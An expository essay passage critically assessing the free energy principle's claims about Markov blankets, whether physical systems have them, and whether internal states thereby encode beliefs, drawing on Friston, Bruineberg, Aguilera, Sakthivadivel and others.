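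They trace the slide to the primordial soup that Friston simulated in 2013. Particles move through a viscous fluid under short-range mechanical and electrochemical forces, and a third of the particles cannot exert any electrochemical force on the rest. At the end of the run, Friston recorded which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. On a plot of the soup, the blanket particles surround the eight internal ones like a membrane.

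Several choices shaped this picture. Friston counted electrochemical influences and left out mechanical ones, although the simulation contained both. Bruineberg and colleagues describe the choice of eight internal states as mostly arbitrary, and note that a different threshold for what counts as an influence would have changed the network. The membrane-like shape is also less surprising than it looks, because when forces act only at short range, the particles that screen off a clump will usually be the ones next to it.

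Later writers often shift within a few sentences from treating a Markov blanket as part of a model to treating it as part of the world. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Allen and Friston first write that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which a reader can take as a remark about modelling. On the next page, they write that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". In this second passage, the blanket is something an organism must keep to stay alive.

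Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to show why the difference matters. A doctor's hammer can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick, and so can a command from the patient's brain. If the command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is that child's other parent, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. If the spinal neurons are the internal state instead, the blanket still includes the hammer, and it also includes any passer-by's kick that moves the leg.

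The 2013 definition has the same consequence, so the problem is not just that Pearl's rule was never meant for bodies. The definition does not allow external states to influence active states directly, so if the spinal neurons are active states, a hammer that acts on them has to count as a sensory state of the patient.

A more detailed model would include the steps between the hammer and the spine. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. In that model, the signal replaces the hammer in the blanket. The philosopher Michael Anderson, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, observes that there is always a cause closer to the brain than the last one named, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Modellers stop adding detail when it no longer improves their predictions enough to justify the complexity. That point depends on their question and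 their data; a researcher with brain scans, for example, cannot place a blanket around a single neuron.

### Replies to Bruineberg

The article appeared with 35 commentaries, which Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) answered in *The Emperor Is Naked*. Kiefer and Hohwy deny that anyone has wrongly treated a piece of mathematics as a real thing. They appeal to a form of structural realism, the view that successful science describes the structure of the world even where it leaves the nature of things open. If the best model of an organism contains a certain pattern of dependence, such a realist can take the organism to have that pattern too.

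In a commentary published with the article, Matteo Colombo suggests that a realist could answer the hammer example by arguing that a model's accuracy doesn't depend on whether its boundaries are intuitive. If the model is accurate and its blanket refers to something, then the system has that boundary, however odd it seems. Colombo also thinks that treating blankets as mere tools is harder to defend than Bruineberg and colleagues suppose. A tool has to be useful for something, and he finds it unclear what new predictions or successful interventions active-inference models have produced.

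These replies show that a realist position is available, but they don't give a reason to prefer one mapping between model and organism over the others, which Bruineberg and colleagues say is missing. Hohwy had earlier proposed picking the boundary of the system that minimizes the most free energy. But free energy is defined only after someone has sorted the states into internal, external and blanket states, so modellers can use it only to rank boundaries they have already drawn.

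The critics' case is limited, however, because once a modeller has chosen the variables and sorted them into groups, whether the groups satisfy a given definition is a matter of fact. For example, whether the corner entry of Biehl's matrix is zero doesn't depend on what the modeller wants. Andy Clark takes a similar position when he writes that finding a blanket indicates "some kind of boundary" in the system, though he adds that such boundaries can shift over time and that a creature can have several at once.

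Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett, in another of the commentaries, propose that animals may themselves model the boundary between what they control and what they don't, and test it by acting and watching the results. If so, the boundary would be part of the animal's psychology and not only a scientist's choice. This is an empirical suggestion about creatures with minds, and it doesn't address things without minds, such as stones.

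Other critics think Bruineberg and colleagues were too gentle. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets would not serve free-energy theorists' purposes even if everyone accepted that they exist.

### Two proposals from AI alignment

AI alignment researchers want a definition of an agent's boundary because an AI system has to be able to locate people's boundaries to respect them. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world into an environment, a passive boundary, an active boundary and the "viscera" inside. He measures two leaks from one moment to the next. The inward leak is the information that the environment carries about the next state of the viscera and active boundary, beyond what the present viscera and boundary already give. The outward leak is the information that the viscera carry about the next state of the environment and passive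 boundary, beyond what the present environment and boundary already give.

Critch calls this a directed Markov blanket. When both leaks are zero, it amounts to Friston's first definition in discrete time, so the people passing notes through a door would have one. The definition has the advantage of allowing degrees of leakage, so a person can still have a boundary even though skin lets some things through.

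In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) objects to defining agents' boundaries as Markov blankets at all. In a network with a variable for every place at every moment, a blanket is a fixed set of variables, chosen before anyone knows their values. One can draw such a set around a rock that stays put or a planet on a predictable course. But a cat goes left or right depending on what it hears, so no fixed set can enclose all of the cat and nothing else.

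A modeller could instead use a variable such as "the state of the cat's skin, wherever the cat is". Demski replies that a modeller with such a variable has already found the cat and does not need a blanket to find it. After discussion in the comments, he qualified his title to exempt "non-causal" blankets, whose variables need not be nodes in the causal network. The skin variable can illustrate this exception, since its value depends on many places at once. The corrected argument no longer rules out blankets for moving agents, but it does show that a place-by-place map of physical causes will not yield them unless the modeller also decides what to follow.

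### Whose goal?

In an earlier draft, Bruineberg and colleagues take a single network, label one variable as internal, and find its blanket. When they label a neighbouring variable as internal instead, they get a different blanket. Someone must therefore decide what is internal before looking for the blanket, so finding the blanket cannot reveal what is internal.

The argument for goals depends on this choice. The same draft quotes Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018), who hold that one can think of any system with a Markov blanket as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'" that is gathering evidence for its own existence. If that is right, drawing a blanket is enough to identify an agent, and the characteristic states of whatever is inside the blanket become the agent's preferences.

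Suppose the patient's two-year fever comes from a chronic infection. Her doctor draws the boundary around the patient, and a microbiologist draws it around one of the bacteria. If both boundaries satisfy the definitions, step 5 gives the patient and the bacterium each a goal, and an antibiotic may serve one goal while frustrating the other. This isn't a problem, because patients and bacteria do have different interests. But a third modeller could draw the boundary around the patient and her bacteria together. If that boundary also satisfies the definitions, the combination has its own goal, which includes continued infection, because that is the state it is usually in.

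The choice also includes which side of a single blanket to treat as internal. All four definitions stay the same if one swaps internal with external states and sensory with active ones, so if a cell has a blanket, the surrounding fluid has the same one. For the fluid, the cell's filaments are the sensory states and its membrane is the active part. Steps 3 to 5 apply equally well to the fluid, and under them it has beliefs about the cell and a preference for its own usual condition.

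A defender can accept all of these goals at once without contradiction, but cannot use the blanket to explain why biologists talk about what the cell is trying to do and never say the same of the fluid. Biologists had picked out the cell before anyone looked for a blanket, because it repairs its membrane, takes in food and divides.

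## Which systems have Markov blankets

The claim that every persisting system has goals requires every persisting system to have a Markov blanket. Friston argued in 2013 that short-range forces are enough to produce one. Since 2021, researchers have tested his argument against particular equations and simulations. Most check whether the inside and outside are independent at a single moment, given the blanket's state at that moment.

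### Weakly coupled linear systems

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, solved some of the simplest equations for a system with sensory and active states. Every variable returns towards its average at the same rate, noise of equal strength acts on each one, and the variables weakly influence one another. External and internal states influence each other only through the sensory and active states. Biehl's four-variable example has the same form but much stronger influences. When the influences are weak, one can calculate the direct effects first, then add the smaller two-step effects, and so on.

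For the system to have a blanket, the entry in the matrix *U* that links external and internal states has to be zero. Direct effects contribute nothing to this entry. Effects that take two steps contribute

−¼ [ *c*(*s*→*η*) *c*(*s*→*μ*) + *c*(*a*→*η*) *c*(*a*→*μ*) ]

Here *c*(*s*→*η*) is how strongly the sensory state acts on the external state, the other terms follow the same pattern, and the noise has strength 1. Earlier blanket states affect both the internal and external states in ways that the blanket's present state does not reveal.

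Suppose every permitted influence has a strength of 0.1, a tenth of the pull that returns each variable to its average. The correlation between inside and outside is then about 0.017, and knowing the blanket lowers it to about 0.005. The blanket condition nearly holds, but mainly because weakly coupled variables are barely correlated to begin with. Doubling the strength of the influences roughly quadruples the remaining correlation. In Biehl's example, where the strength is 2/3, the remaining correlation is 0.15.

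A system has an exact blanket only if the two products in the formula are zero or cancel each other out. Aguilera and colleagues identify two arrangements in which they are zero. In the first, influence runs one way around a loop, from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external ones. In the second, the states form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, and neighbouring states influence each other. When the influences are stronger, both arrangements generally lose their blankets, except for chains in which the influence at each link is equal in both directions.

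The limits on solenoidal flow are harder to meet. To first order, the circulation between two variables is half the difference between their influences on each other, so if circulation between groups is banned, any two groups must affect each other equally. An animal whose eyes respond to the sun would have to affect the sun just as much. The looser limits that Friston and colleagues adopted in their reply to Biehl avoid this problem by permitting circulation between external and sensory states, but they still ban it between external and active states. To first order, muscles could then act directly on the world only if the world acted directly on the muscles, which the definition of an active state forbids, so the muscles could have only a weaker, second-order effect. Aguilera and colleagues object that living things depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings, for instance to take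 in energy and to keep their insides different from the outside.

### The average flow and the flow of the average

Each state of the blanket has a most likely external state. Free-energy theorists want to describe this most likely state as moving downhill on free energy as the blanket changes. But their derivation concerns the average flow, which is the external state's rate of change averaged over all the moments when the blanket is in a given state. Aguilera and colleagues show that the average flow differs from the rate of change of the most likely state, even in linear systems.

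The difference appears with just two variables. Suppose an external variable and a blanket variable influence each other equally, with strength 0.1. When the blanket variable is 1 unit above its average, the most likely value of the external variable is 0.1 above its own average. As the blanket variable returns to its average, this most likely value falls, at first by about 0.1 per unit of time. But the external variable's average flow when the blanket variable is 1 unit above its average is zero, because the pull towards the external variable's own average (−0.1) exactly offsets the push from the blanket variable (+0.1).

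The strict limits on solenoidal flow require equal influence in both directions, so in the weakly coupled systems that meet those limits, the average flow is zero to first order while the most likely state keeps moving. In simulations, Aguilera and colleagues let the average flow drive a variable and compared it with the true most likely state. The variable drifted away from that state because the average flow leaves out the noise and the errors accumulated. In another of their examples, the system spirals in towards its resting point while the average flow points away from it.

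Friston and colleagues had already made the weaker claim that systems appear to perform inference only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that organisms maximize fitness on average, which might be true of a population but predict very little about one animal. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, discuss how earlier papers became ambiguous about the flow of the most likely state, but argue that the critique misinterprets the gradients of surprisal and free energy.

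### Replies about blankets

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that an absence of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and they derive the further condition that is needed. Each variable other than the external one has a circulation with the external variable and an entry in *U* with the internal variable. If the external and internal variables don't influence each other directly, there is a blanket exactly when the products of these two quantities, one product per variable, sum to zero.

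Heins and Da Costa also question the word "rare", because how rare a kind of system is depends on which systems one expects to meet. If each variable interacts only with its neighbours, most of the products contain a zero, so their sum is likely to be zero. They leave it to future work to test whether realistic models behave this way.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the critique mathematically correct but not fatal. He concedes that the principle reveals little about linear systems, which he considers uninteresting in themselves. The stone's temperature is a linear system because it drifts back to 20 °C at a rate proportional to its distance from 20 °C. By this account, the principle applies to the stone but reveals nothing interesting about it, which falls far short of attributing a goal to it.

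He also recommends defining blankets by paths instead of states. Under the path-based definition, which covers the blanket's whole history, the systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied do have Markov blankets if the two sides were statistically independent at the start. But this definition requires little more than the absence of direct influence between the two sides. A thick enough shell around almost any region of matter would meet it, whether or not the region contains a distinct thing.

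*On Bayesian Mechanics* instead concludes that Markov blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. It likens the systems in the critique to a few damped springs.

### Two nonlinear tests

Aguilera and colleagues expected Markov blankets to be rarer in nonlinear systems than in linear ones. Friston and others had pointed to an apparent exception, a pair of Lorenz systems coupled through one variable each. A Lorenz system is a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. Friston and others found a blanket in the pair after approximating its steady-state density by a bell curve.

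Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, repeated the test without that approximation. They ran ten million trajectories and estimated the conditional mutual information, which is how much one can learn about the outside from the inside when one already knows the blanket. It is zero only if the two are independent given the blanket, and unlike an ordinary correlation it also detects curved relationships. The estimate was close to zero with the coupling switched off but clearly above zero with it on, so the approximation had produced the blanket. They add that the original paper claimed a blanket only for the approximated system.

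Their other test used an Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which each unit points up or down and influences its neighbours. They calculated the probabilities exactly for six units. The system settled into thermodynamic equilibrium and had a perfect blanket when the influences were symmetric. With asymmetric influences the blanket failed, and the failure tended to grow with the system's distance from equilibrium. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) calls blankets "highly unusual" in living things, which are far from equilibrium. Six variables are very few, however, and these tests do not settle what happens in systems with millions.

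### Weak blankets in large systems

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, tries to show that larger systems are more likely to have Markov blankets. It would be strange for an organism to have a strict blanket, since organisms constantly exchange material with their surroundings. He therefore defines a weak blanket, which has to screen only the quantities that a thing's existence depends on, over a timescale long enough for fast exchanges to average out. For example, a cell might have a weak blanket that screens its volume over an hour, even though ions cross its membrane every millisecond.

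He measures how far a system is from a strict blanket with a "blanket index", which adds up Heins and Da Costa's sum of products over all pairs of external and internal variables. The index is zero for a strict blanket and small for a weak one, but he sets no threshold for "small".

The proof treats the products as random. In a system with *n* variables, each pair has *n* − 1 products. Sakthivadivel assumes that they are independent of one another, that none exceeds some fixed size, and that they average zero. Positive and negative products then tend to cancel. The probability that a pair's sum exceeds a fraction *ε* of its largest possible value is less than

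2 exp(−½ (*n* − 1) *ε*²)

With *ε* at 0.1, this limit is about 1.2 for a hundred products, which rules out nothing, and less than 10⁻²¹ for ten thousand.

The theorem concerns the index as a fraction of its maximum, and this fraction can shrink while the index itself grows. If each product is +1 or −1 at random, a hundred of them typically sum to about 10, which is 10 per cent of the maximum. Ten thousand typically sum to about 100, which is only 1 per cent of the maximum but ten times as far from zero, the value a strict blanket requires. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that he has proved *relative* blanketedness. The sum itself can stay small if each variable interacts with only a few neighbours, so that most products are zero, but this is due to the short range of the interactions, and adding variables is not enough to ensure it.

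His assumptions also limit the result, since he grants that they describe a particular class of complex systems and not physical systems in general. He reports that Friston now favours restricting the claim to "almost all sufficiently complex physical systems". In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) nevertheless cites the result more broadly, as proof that, as systems grow, "essentially all" of them will have blankets "in the appropriate sense". He uses it to answer critics who argued that some interesting systems have no blankets, and suggests that it may help with candle flames.

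An approximate blanket lets a modeller ignore the outside when predicting a few chosen quantities over a chosen period, with some error. That error can be large even if the blanket looks nearly perfect when variables are checked in pairs, because small correlations can add up. Suppose that, given the blanket, an external variable has a correlation of 0.1 with each of 1,000 internal variables, and that the rest of the variation in each internal variable is independent noise. Any one internal variable then accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in the external variable that the blanket leaves unexplained, but all 1,000 together account for 91 per cent.

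### Self-replicating chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested for blankets in a large nonlinear system that contains recognizable individuals. The Gray-Scott model describes two chemicals, an activator and a substrate, that diffuse across a surface. The activator consumes substrate to make more of itself, while fresh substrate flows in and activator decays. Pearson discovered in 1993 that the activator can form spots that grow and divide. When crowded, the spots also compete for substrate and die.

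Pearson simulated the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, where a typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels. He recorded the average activator concentration in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it. He treated the flux, the net rate at which each chemical diffuses across the spot's edge, as the blanket. One long run supplied 96,315 observations, each of one spot at one moment. Because observations from a single run are not fully independent, he also ran 2,500 separate simulations in three sets.

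The long run gave a correlation of −0.240 between inside and outside, and accounting for flux weakened it to −0.190. Accounting for a Markov blanket should remove all the linear dependence between inside and outside, but flux removed only 38 to 40 per cent of it, measured as shared variance, across the long run and the separate sets.

The nonlinear test gave a worse result. Conditioning on flux raised the mutual information between inside and outside by 73 per cent, from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. Part of the contrast with the linear test comes from how Pearson used the fluxes of the two chemicals, which rise and fall almost in step. He merged them into one number for the linear test but used both in the nonlinear test. When he put both into the linear test, the remaining correlation was larger too.

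Pearson's explanation is that flux depends on the *difference* between the concentrations on the two sides. Suppose an observer infers from the flux that the concentration is 0.2 higher inside than outside. If the observer then learns that the concentration inside is 0.3, they can work out that it is 0.1 outside, even if the two were unrelated to begin with. Statisticians call a variable like flux a collider because two other variables influence it. Pearl's burglar alarm, which both movement and power surges can set off, is another example.

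To check this, Pearson replaced flux with the concentrations at the boundary. These lowered the mutual information by 19 per cent, to 0.061 nats, whereas flux had raised it. The concentrations therefore screen slightly, but neither they nor flux come close to forming a Markov blanket.

He then conditioned on flux together with a band of the surrounding field, and measured how much the inside still revealed about the area beyond the band. For comparison, he did the same with disks of equal size placed where there was no spot. The remaining dependence, in nats, was:

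| | No band, flux only | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Around empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

(The true quantity cannot be negative, so the values below zero are estimation error.)

A band about one radius thick therefore screens a spot from what lies beyond the band. This agrees with Friston's view that short-range interactions make distant things conditionally independent. But an even thinner band screens an empty disk, so the screening comes from diffusion and does not distinguish the spots as individuals. If having a blanket were enough to have a goal, the gaps between the spots would also have goals.

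Each side of the boundary contains thousands of concentrations, and Pearson reduced each side to a single average. Averaging can hide a dependence between inside and outside but cannot create one, provided that the choice of regions does not depend on the values in them. The failures of flux and boundary concentration are therefore more trustworthy than the success of the band, since two averages can be independent while finer details are still related. However, those failures may also result from how coarsely Pearson described the blanket, since a more detailed record of the boundary might screen better than the few numbers used.

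Crowding and the age and size of the spots did not explain the result. A different method of outlining the spots also gave a rise in mutual information, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The test covers only one setting of one model. Friston's derivation assumes noise, but the equations contain none, and Pearson looked at single moments rather than histories.

### Stones, flames and cells

The clearest positive result is for systems at thermodynamic equilibrium, where the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy), with energy in suitable units. If the inside and outside do not interact directly, the energy is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the outside and the blanket and one that depends on the inside and the blanket. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the probability splits into two factors, as a Markov blanket requires.

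A stone at the same temperature as its surroundings fits this description well, if its blanket is defined as a surface layer too thick for atoms on either side to affect each other directly. But a stone at equilibrium does nothing to maintain itself, and an organism reaches equilibrium with its surroundings only after it dies. The blanket condition is therefore most certain to hold for things that few people would say have goals.

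The small nonequilibrium systems mostly fail the test at a single moment, except under special arrangements of influences. Pearson's spots fail it for every thin boundary he tried. Sakthivadivel also would not expect a blanket in other cases, such as things decaying into their surroundings and parts of a larger whole that mix strongly with one another.

Software can now draw a boundary around a flame or other moving pattern, but it does not test whether the boundary is a Markov blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* explains that the number of possible blankets grows too fast to search them all. Its algorithm instead assumes that a few hidden variables with a blanket structure drive everything observed, and works out which parts of the system belong to which group. If a flame has a blanket, the algorithm can find the best place to put it.

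Cells, brains and whole animals are the cases that matter most to the principle, but Pearson describes the claims about real biology as untested. A comparable experiment on a living cell would have to record the cell's interior, its membrane and the nearby fluid simultaneously, many thousands of times. It would also need a control like Pearson's empty disks, in which the experimenter draws a shell as thick as the membrane in fluid where there is no cell.

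## How internal states come to count as beliefs

Step 3 of the argument is that a system with a Markov blanket has internal states that encode beliefs about the outside. Free-energy theorists base this claim on the free energy lemma, which Friston stated in 2013 and later rewrote with colleagues. If a rule maps the most likely internal state, given the blanket, to the matching distribution over external states, an observer who knows the rule can read that internal state as a belief about the outside.

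### Beliefs in a metal block

Three metal blocks stand in a row in a room. Heat flows between neighbouring blocks, and the left and right blocks also lose heat to the room. Random disturbances of equal strength act on all three. If temperatures count from room temperature, and the units are convenient, the blocks obey these equations:

left: d*η* = (−2*η* + *b*) d*t* + noise

middle: d*b* = (*η* − 2*b* + *μ*) d*t* + noise

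right: d*μ* = (*b* − 2*μ*) d*t* + noise

The left block plays the part of the external state, the middle block the blanket and the right block the internal state. (A single variable stands for the whole blanket, so the example leaves out the difference between sensory and active states.) With noise of strength 1, the temperatures settle into a bell curve with this matrix *U*:

| | left | middle | right |
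|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| middle | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| right | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The zeros in the corners mean that the left and right blocks are independent once the middle block's temperature is known, so the middle block is a Markov blanket.

When the middle block is 2 degrees above room temperature, the left block's temperature has a mean of 1 degree above room temperature and a variance of ½. The right block's most likely temperature is also 1 degree above room temperature. Relative to room temperature, both values are always half the middle block's temperature. An observer can therefore get the correct posterior for the left block's temperature by using the right block's most likely temperature as the mean and ½ as the variance. In this technical sense, the right block encodes a belief about the left one.

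Suppose we insulate the right block from the middle one, which sets the entries linking them to zero. The corner entries are still zero, so the blanket remains. But the right block's most likely temperature is now room temperature whatever the middle block is doing. No rule can recover the left block's distribution from it, so the right block's state no longer counts as a belief about the left block. This is an exception to the claim by Millidge and colleagues that such a rule always exists in linear systems.

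In the *Path integrals* paper, Friston and colleagues add the missing condition that different histories of the blanket must lead to different most likely histories of the interior. They include this condition in their definition of a "particle", their word for a thing, so the insulated block would not count as the inside of one. For nonlinear systems, they argue that many of the possible maps meet the condition because the space of continuous paths has infinitely many dimensions. This makes it plausible that some systems qualify, but it leaves open whether a particular cell does. For example, an interior that responds only to the average of two surface temperatures will be in the same state when they are 1 and 3 as when they are both 2, even though those readings may be evidence of quite different surroundings.

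Researchers usually find a map for a complicated system by fitting one to data. In their reply to Biehl, Friston and colleagues did this for a simulated clump of molecules. They looked for the pattern of motion outside the clump that correlated most strongly with the chemistry inside, then fitted a curve that predicted the motion from the chemistry. The fit shows that the interior carried information about its surroundings. However, because they chose the pattern for its strong correlation, the closeness of the fit exaggerates how well the interior tracks its surroundings in general.

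### The lemma of 2013

Friston began with an apparent paradox, in which a system's internal states "behave as if they know where they are" among external states they cannot reach. The equation of motion for the internal states does not contain the external states, yet one can rewrite it as a climb towards higher values of a density that includes them. His solution was that the climb follows the density averaged over the external states.

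Friston then assigned to each internal state a variational density *q*, which he called arbitrary, and claimed that internal and active states move downhill on the resulting free energy. Apart from the solenoidal flow, these states already move downhill on surprisal, and free energy is surprisal plus the divergence between *q* and the true posterior. The same motion can therefore follow both slopes only if the divergence has no slope. Friston inferred that the divergence must be at its minimum, so *q* must equal the posterior. He concluded that the internal states "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

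The metal blocks show the problem with this. The natural choice for *q* is a bell curve centred on the right block's temperature, with a variance of ½. Its divergence from the posterior is (*μ* − *b*/2)², which does have a slope. If the middle and right blocks are both at 2 degrees, the right block cools at a rate of 2, but descent on free energy would cool it at a rate of 4. The two rates agree only when the right block is at its most likely temperature, where both are zero.

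The slope disappears everywhere only if the mean of *q* does not depend on the right block's temperature. A fixed belief that the left block is 1,000 degrees hotter than the room meets this condition. The divergence is then very large, but it doesn't change as the right block warms or cools, so the free energy gives the correct equation of motion. Biehl and colleagues proved in general that a divergence with no slope can be arbitrarily large, so the equality that Friston needed does not follow.

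They also proved by counterexample that some systems satisfying both the 2013 and 2019 definitions of a blanket have no suitable *q*, so the lemma as Friston first stated it is false. Active states are one reason it fails. Suppose an animal is pushing on a door, so that the position of its paw is evidence about the position of the door. If the paw moves while the internal states stay the same, the posterior changes but *q* does not, because *q* depends only on the internal states. The divergence between them therefore changes, which contradicts the lemma.

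The lemma becomes trivially true if *q* may also depend on the blanket states, because *q* can then be set equal to the posterior. Biehl and colleagues consider whether Friston meant this and left the blanket states out of his notation, as statisticians often leave out their data. They object that a statistician's data stay fixed while the belief is adjusted, whereas an animal's sensations keep changing, partly because of what it does. Even if Friston did mean this, a belief that depends on both the blanket and internal states is not encoded by the internal states alone.

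### Does the size of the error matter?

Friston and colleagues accept that the divergence can be arbitrarily large but deny that this matters. Only the free energy's slope affects motion, so adding a constant doesn't change the motion. They also say that the divergence isn't guaranteed to be constant.

The account of the motion is correct, but if the same motion is compatible with both an accurate belief and one that is wrong by 1,000 degrees, it cannot show that the system has inferred anything about its surroundings.

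Their reply interprets the lemma in two ways. The exact reading stipulates that *q* is the posterior, so the divergence is zero, but does not specify how the internal states represent it. The approximate reading gives *q* a definite form, such as a bell curve, so *q* is no longer guaranteed to match the posterior. The system then looks as if it is "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

They also object that Biehl and colleagues attacked an outdated version. Later papers assign the belief to the average or most likely internal state for a given blanket state, rather than to the system's actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples do not apply to this version, but call it a different proposal. The most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it contains no information that the blanket lacks. Biehl and colleagues therefore doubt that the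 interior encodes the belief.

The difference between a most likely state and an actual one is large in the metal blocks. If an observer uses the right block's actual temperature to estimate the left block's, the average squared error is 1. Guessing room temperature every time gives a smaller error of 0.75, and using half the middle block's temperature as the estimate gives 0.5. The right block's supposed belief, if read from its temperature at a single moment, is therefore less accurate than a guess made without measuring any block.

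Friston and colleagues claim only that internal states perform inference on average, and they compare this to the way neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus. Averaging is a reasonable way to find a response hidden by noise. But an animal has to act on its brain's current state, and a good average will not help if that state is a poor guide to the animal's surroundings.

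Memory raises another difficulty. Millidge and colleagues credit Biehl with the observation that when a blanket is defined at a single moment, the interior can hold no information about the outside that the blanket lacks. For example, a squirrel's brain could hold no more information about where the squirrel buried a nut than its sense organs and muscles hold at that moment. The *Path integrals* version avoids this problem because the blanket's history includes the burying of the nut. The brain can then retain information that the eyes and paws have lost, but no more than their complete history contains.

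### Belief as the correct posterior

The *Path integrals* version of the lemma takes the exact reading and applies it to whole histories. Friston and colleagues derive it as follows:

1. The inside and outside are not directly coupled, so their histories are independent given the history of the blanket.
2. Each blanket history therefore determines a most likely internal history.
3. If different blanket histories lead to different most likely internal histories, each of these internal histories also goes with one posterior over external histories.
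4. By definition, the belief *q* that an internal history encodes is that posterior.
5. The divergence between *q* and the posterior is then zero, so free energy equals surprisal.
6. The most likely internal history has the lowest surprisal, so it also has the lowest free energy.

They describe the proof as "straightforward by construction", and it is valid. Step 4 introduces the belief by definition. The derivation doesn't show that the interior arrived at the posterior by weighing evidence, because any interior that meets the condition in step 3 has the correct belief from the start. Millidge and colleagues call the equivalent move in the earlier theory "somewhat a mathematical trick", though they think it draws a useful philosophical distinction. In their view, the system always has the ideal posterior, and any other *q* is "the creature and creation of the modeller, not of the system".

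This makes it impossible for a system to reason badly. Suppose a gambler has seen a roulette wheel land on black five times in a row and is certain that red is due. The croupier has spun again, but she cannot yet see where the ball stopped. On a wheel with 18 red pockets out of 37, the chance of red is 49 per cent, whatever happened before. If the gambler's brain meets the conditions of the lemma, its most likely state encodes a 49 per cent belief in red, even as she bets her savings on it. If she then loses, her loss counts as bad luck rather than a failure of reasoning.

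A defender could do what a psychologist who uses active inference would do, and give the gambler a generative model in which red is more likely after a run of black. That model might predict the gambler's bets very well, but it would come from studying the gambler, not from the lemma. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* describes an organism's generative model as "just an interpretation of the nonequilibrium steady state density", and in that density the wheel is fair.

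The example also creates a problem for Hohwy's attempt to derive norms from self-evidencing. He argued that a norm applies only to a system that can make mistakes. On the approximate reading, a system can make mistakes, but the modeller chooses the form of the belief. On the exact reading, the system's most likely internal states always encode the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes.

### Whether the environment has beliefs too

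Swapping the left and right blocks leaves the matrix *U* unchanged, so the left block's most likely temperature encodes a belief about the right block, with the same accuracy as before. Millidge and colleagues accept this symmetry as a general feature of the principle and describe the environment as also inferring the state of the system. The symmetry also holds between a cell and the fluid that shares its blanket.

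In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues argue that noise can break the symmetry. They consider a particle whose own states are free of random fluctuations but whose surroundings are not. Suppose noise acts only on the left block. The right block's temperature is then exactly half a running average of the middle block's, weighted toward recent moments, so it always follows its most likely path. The noise keeps pushing the left block off the path it would otherwise take. Friston and colleagues conclude that such a particle looks as if it acts with a purpose and that its surroundings do not.

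The lack of noise in the interior is a real difference between the two sides. It also answers the complaint about averages, since a noise-free interior is always in its most likely state. But it does not stop the environment from encoding beliefs. The lemma concerns most likely paths, and the environment, the left block, still has such a path even though it seldom follows it exactly. If most likely behaviour is enough for a noisy cell to have beliefs, it is also enough for a noisy environment.

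Noise also doesn't reliably distinguish the side that people would call the believer. Friston and colleagues suggest that large things may be noise-free because their fluctuations average out. A bacterium is small enough for collisions with molecules to knock it about, but the tank of water around it hardly fluctuates when described by its average temperature and flow, so this criterion favors attributing beliefs to the tank over the bacterium.

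The modeller's choices matter here too, because the same particle may count as noisy or noise-free depending on how the modeller classifies its fluctuations. Friston and colleagues note in a footnote that one may be able to turn a noisy particle into a noise-free one by counting the fluctuations in its sensory states as fast external states.

### "Looks as if"

Friston and colleagues ask whether minimizing free energy explains or only describes what happens inside a particle. They answer that internal dynamics are "unknowable (unmeasurable) by construction", because an outside observer can access only the blanket. The most one can say is therefore that the interior *looks as if* it is inferring what lies outside, provided a suitable *q* exists.

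This claim is more careful than critics of the principle sometimes suggest. It doesn't require the right block to contain a representation of the left one or calculate anything. It also fits the ordinary situation of a scientist who has to infer an animal's expectations from what it senses and does.

However, interiors are often measurable in practice. Someone can put a thermometer in the right block, and Friston and colleagues themselves mention that neuroscientists use invasive procedures to observe internal states. The thermometer's readings would confirm the equation for heat flow, but they could not show whether the block is "really" inferring anything, because the as-if claim makes no prediction about the interior that differs from the equation's.

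Other statements of the principle are less careful about its conditions. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* presents it as explaining why anything that physically exists "looks as if it infers the properties of the environment". The insulated block physically exists and has a Markov blanket, but it doesn't look as if it infers anything about the left block. In the journal version of their reply to Biehl, Friston and colleagues move from inference to purpose, saying that the mathematics underpins a "teleological framing" of self-organization. But if the beliefs are only as-if beliefs, the same must be true of any goal that depends on them.

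### What the lemma predicts

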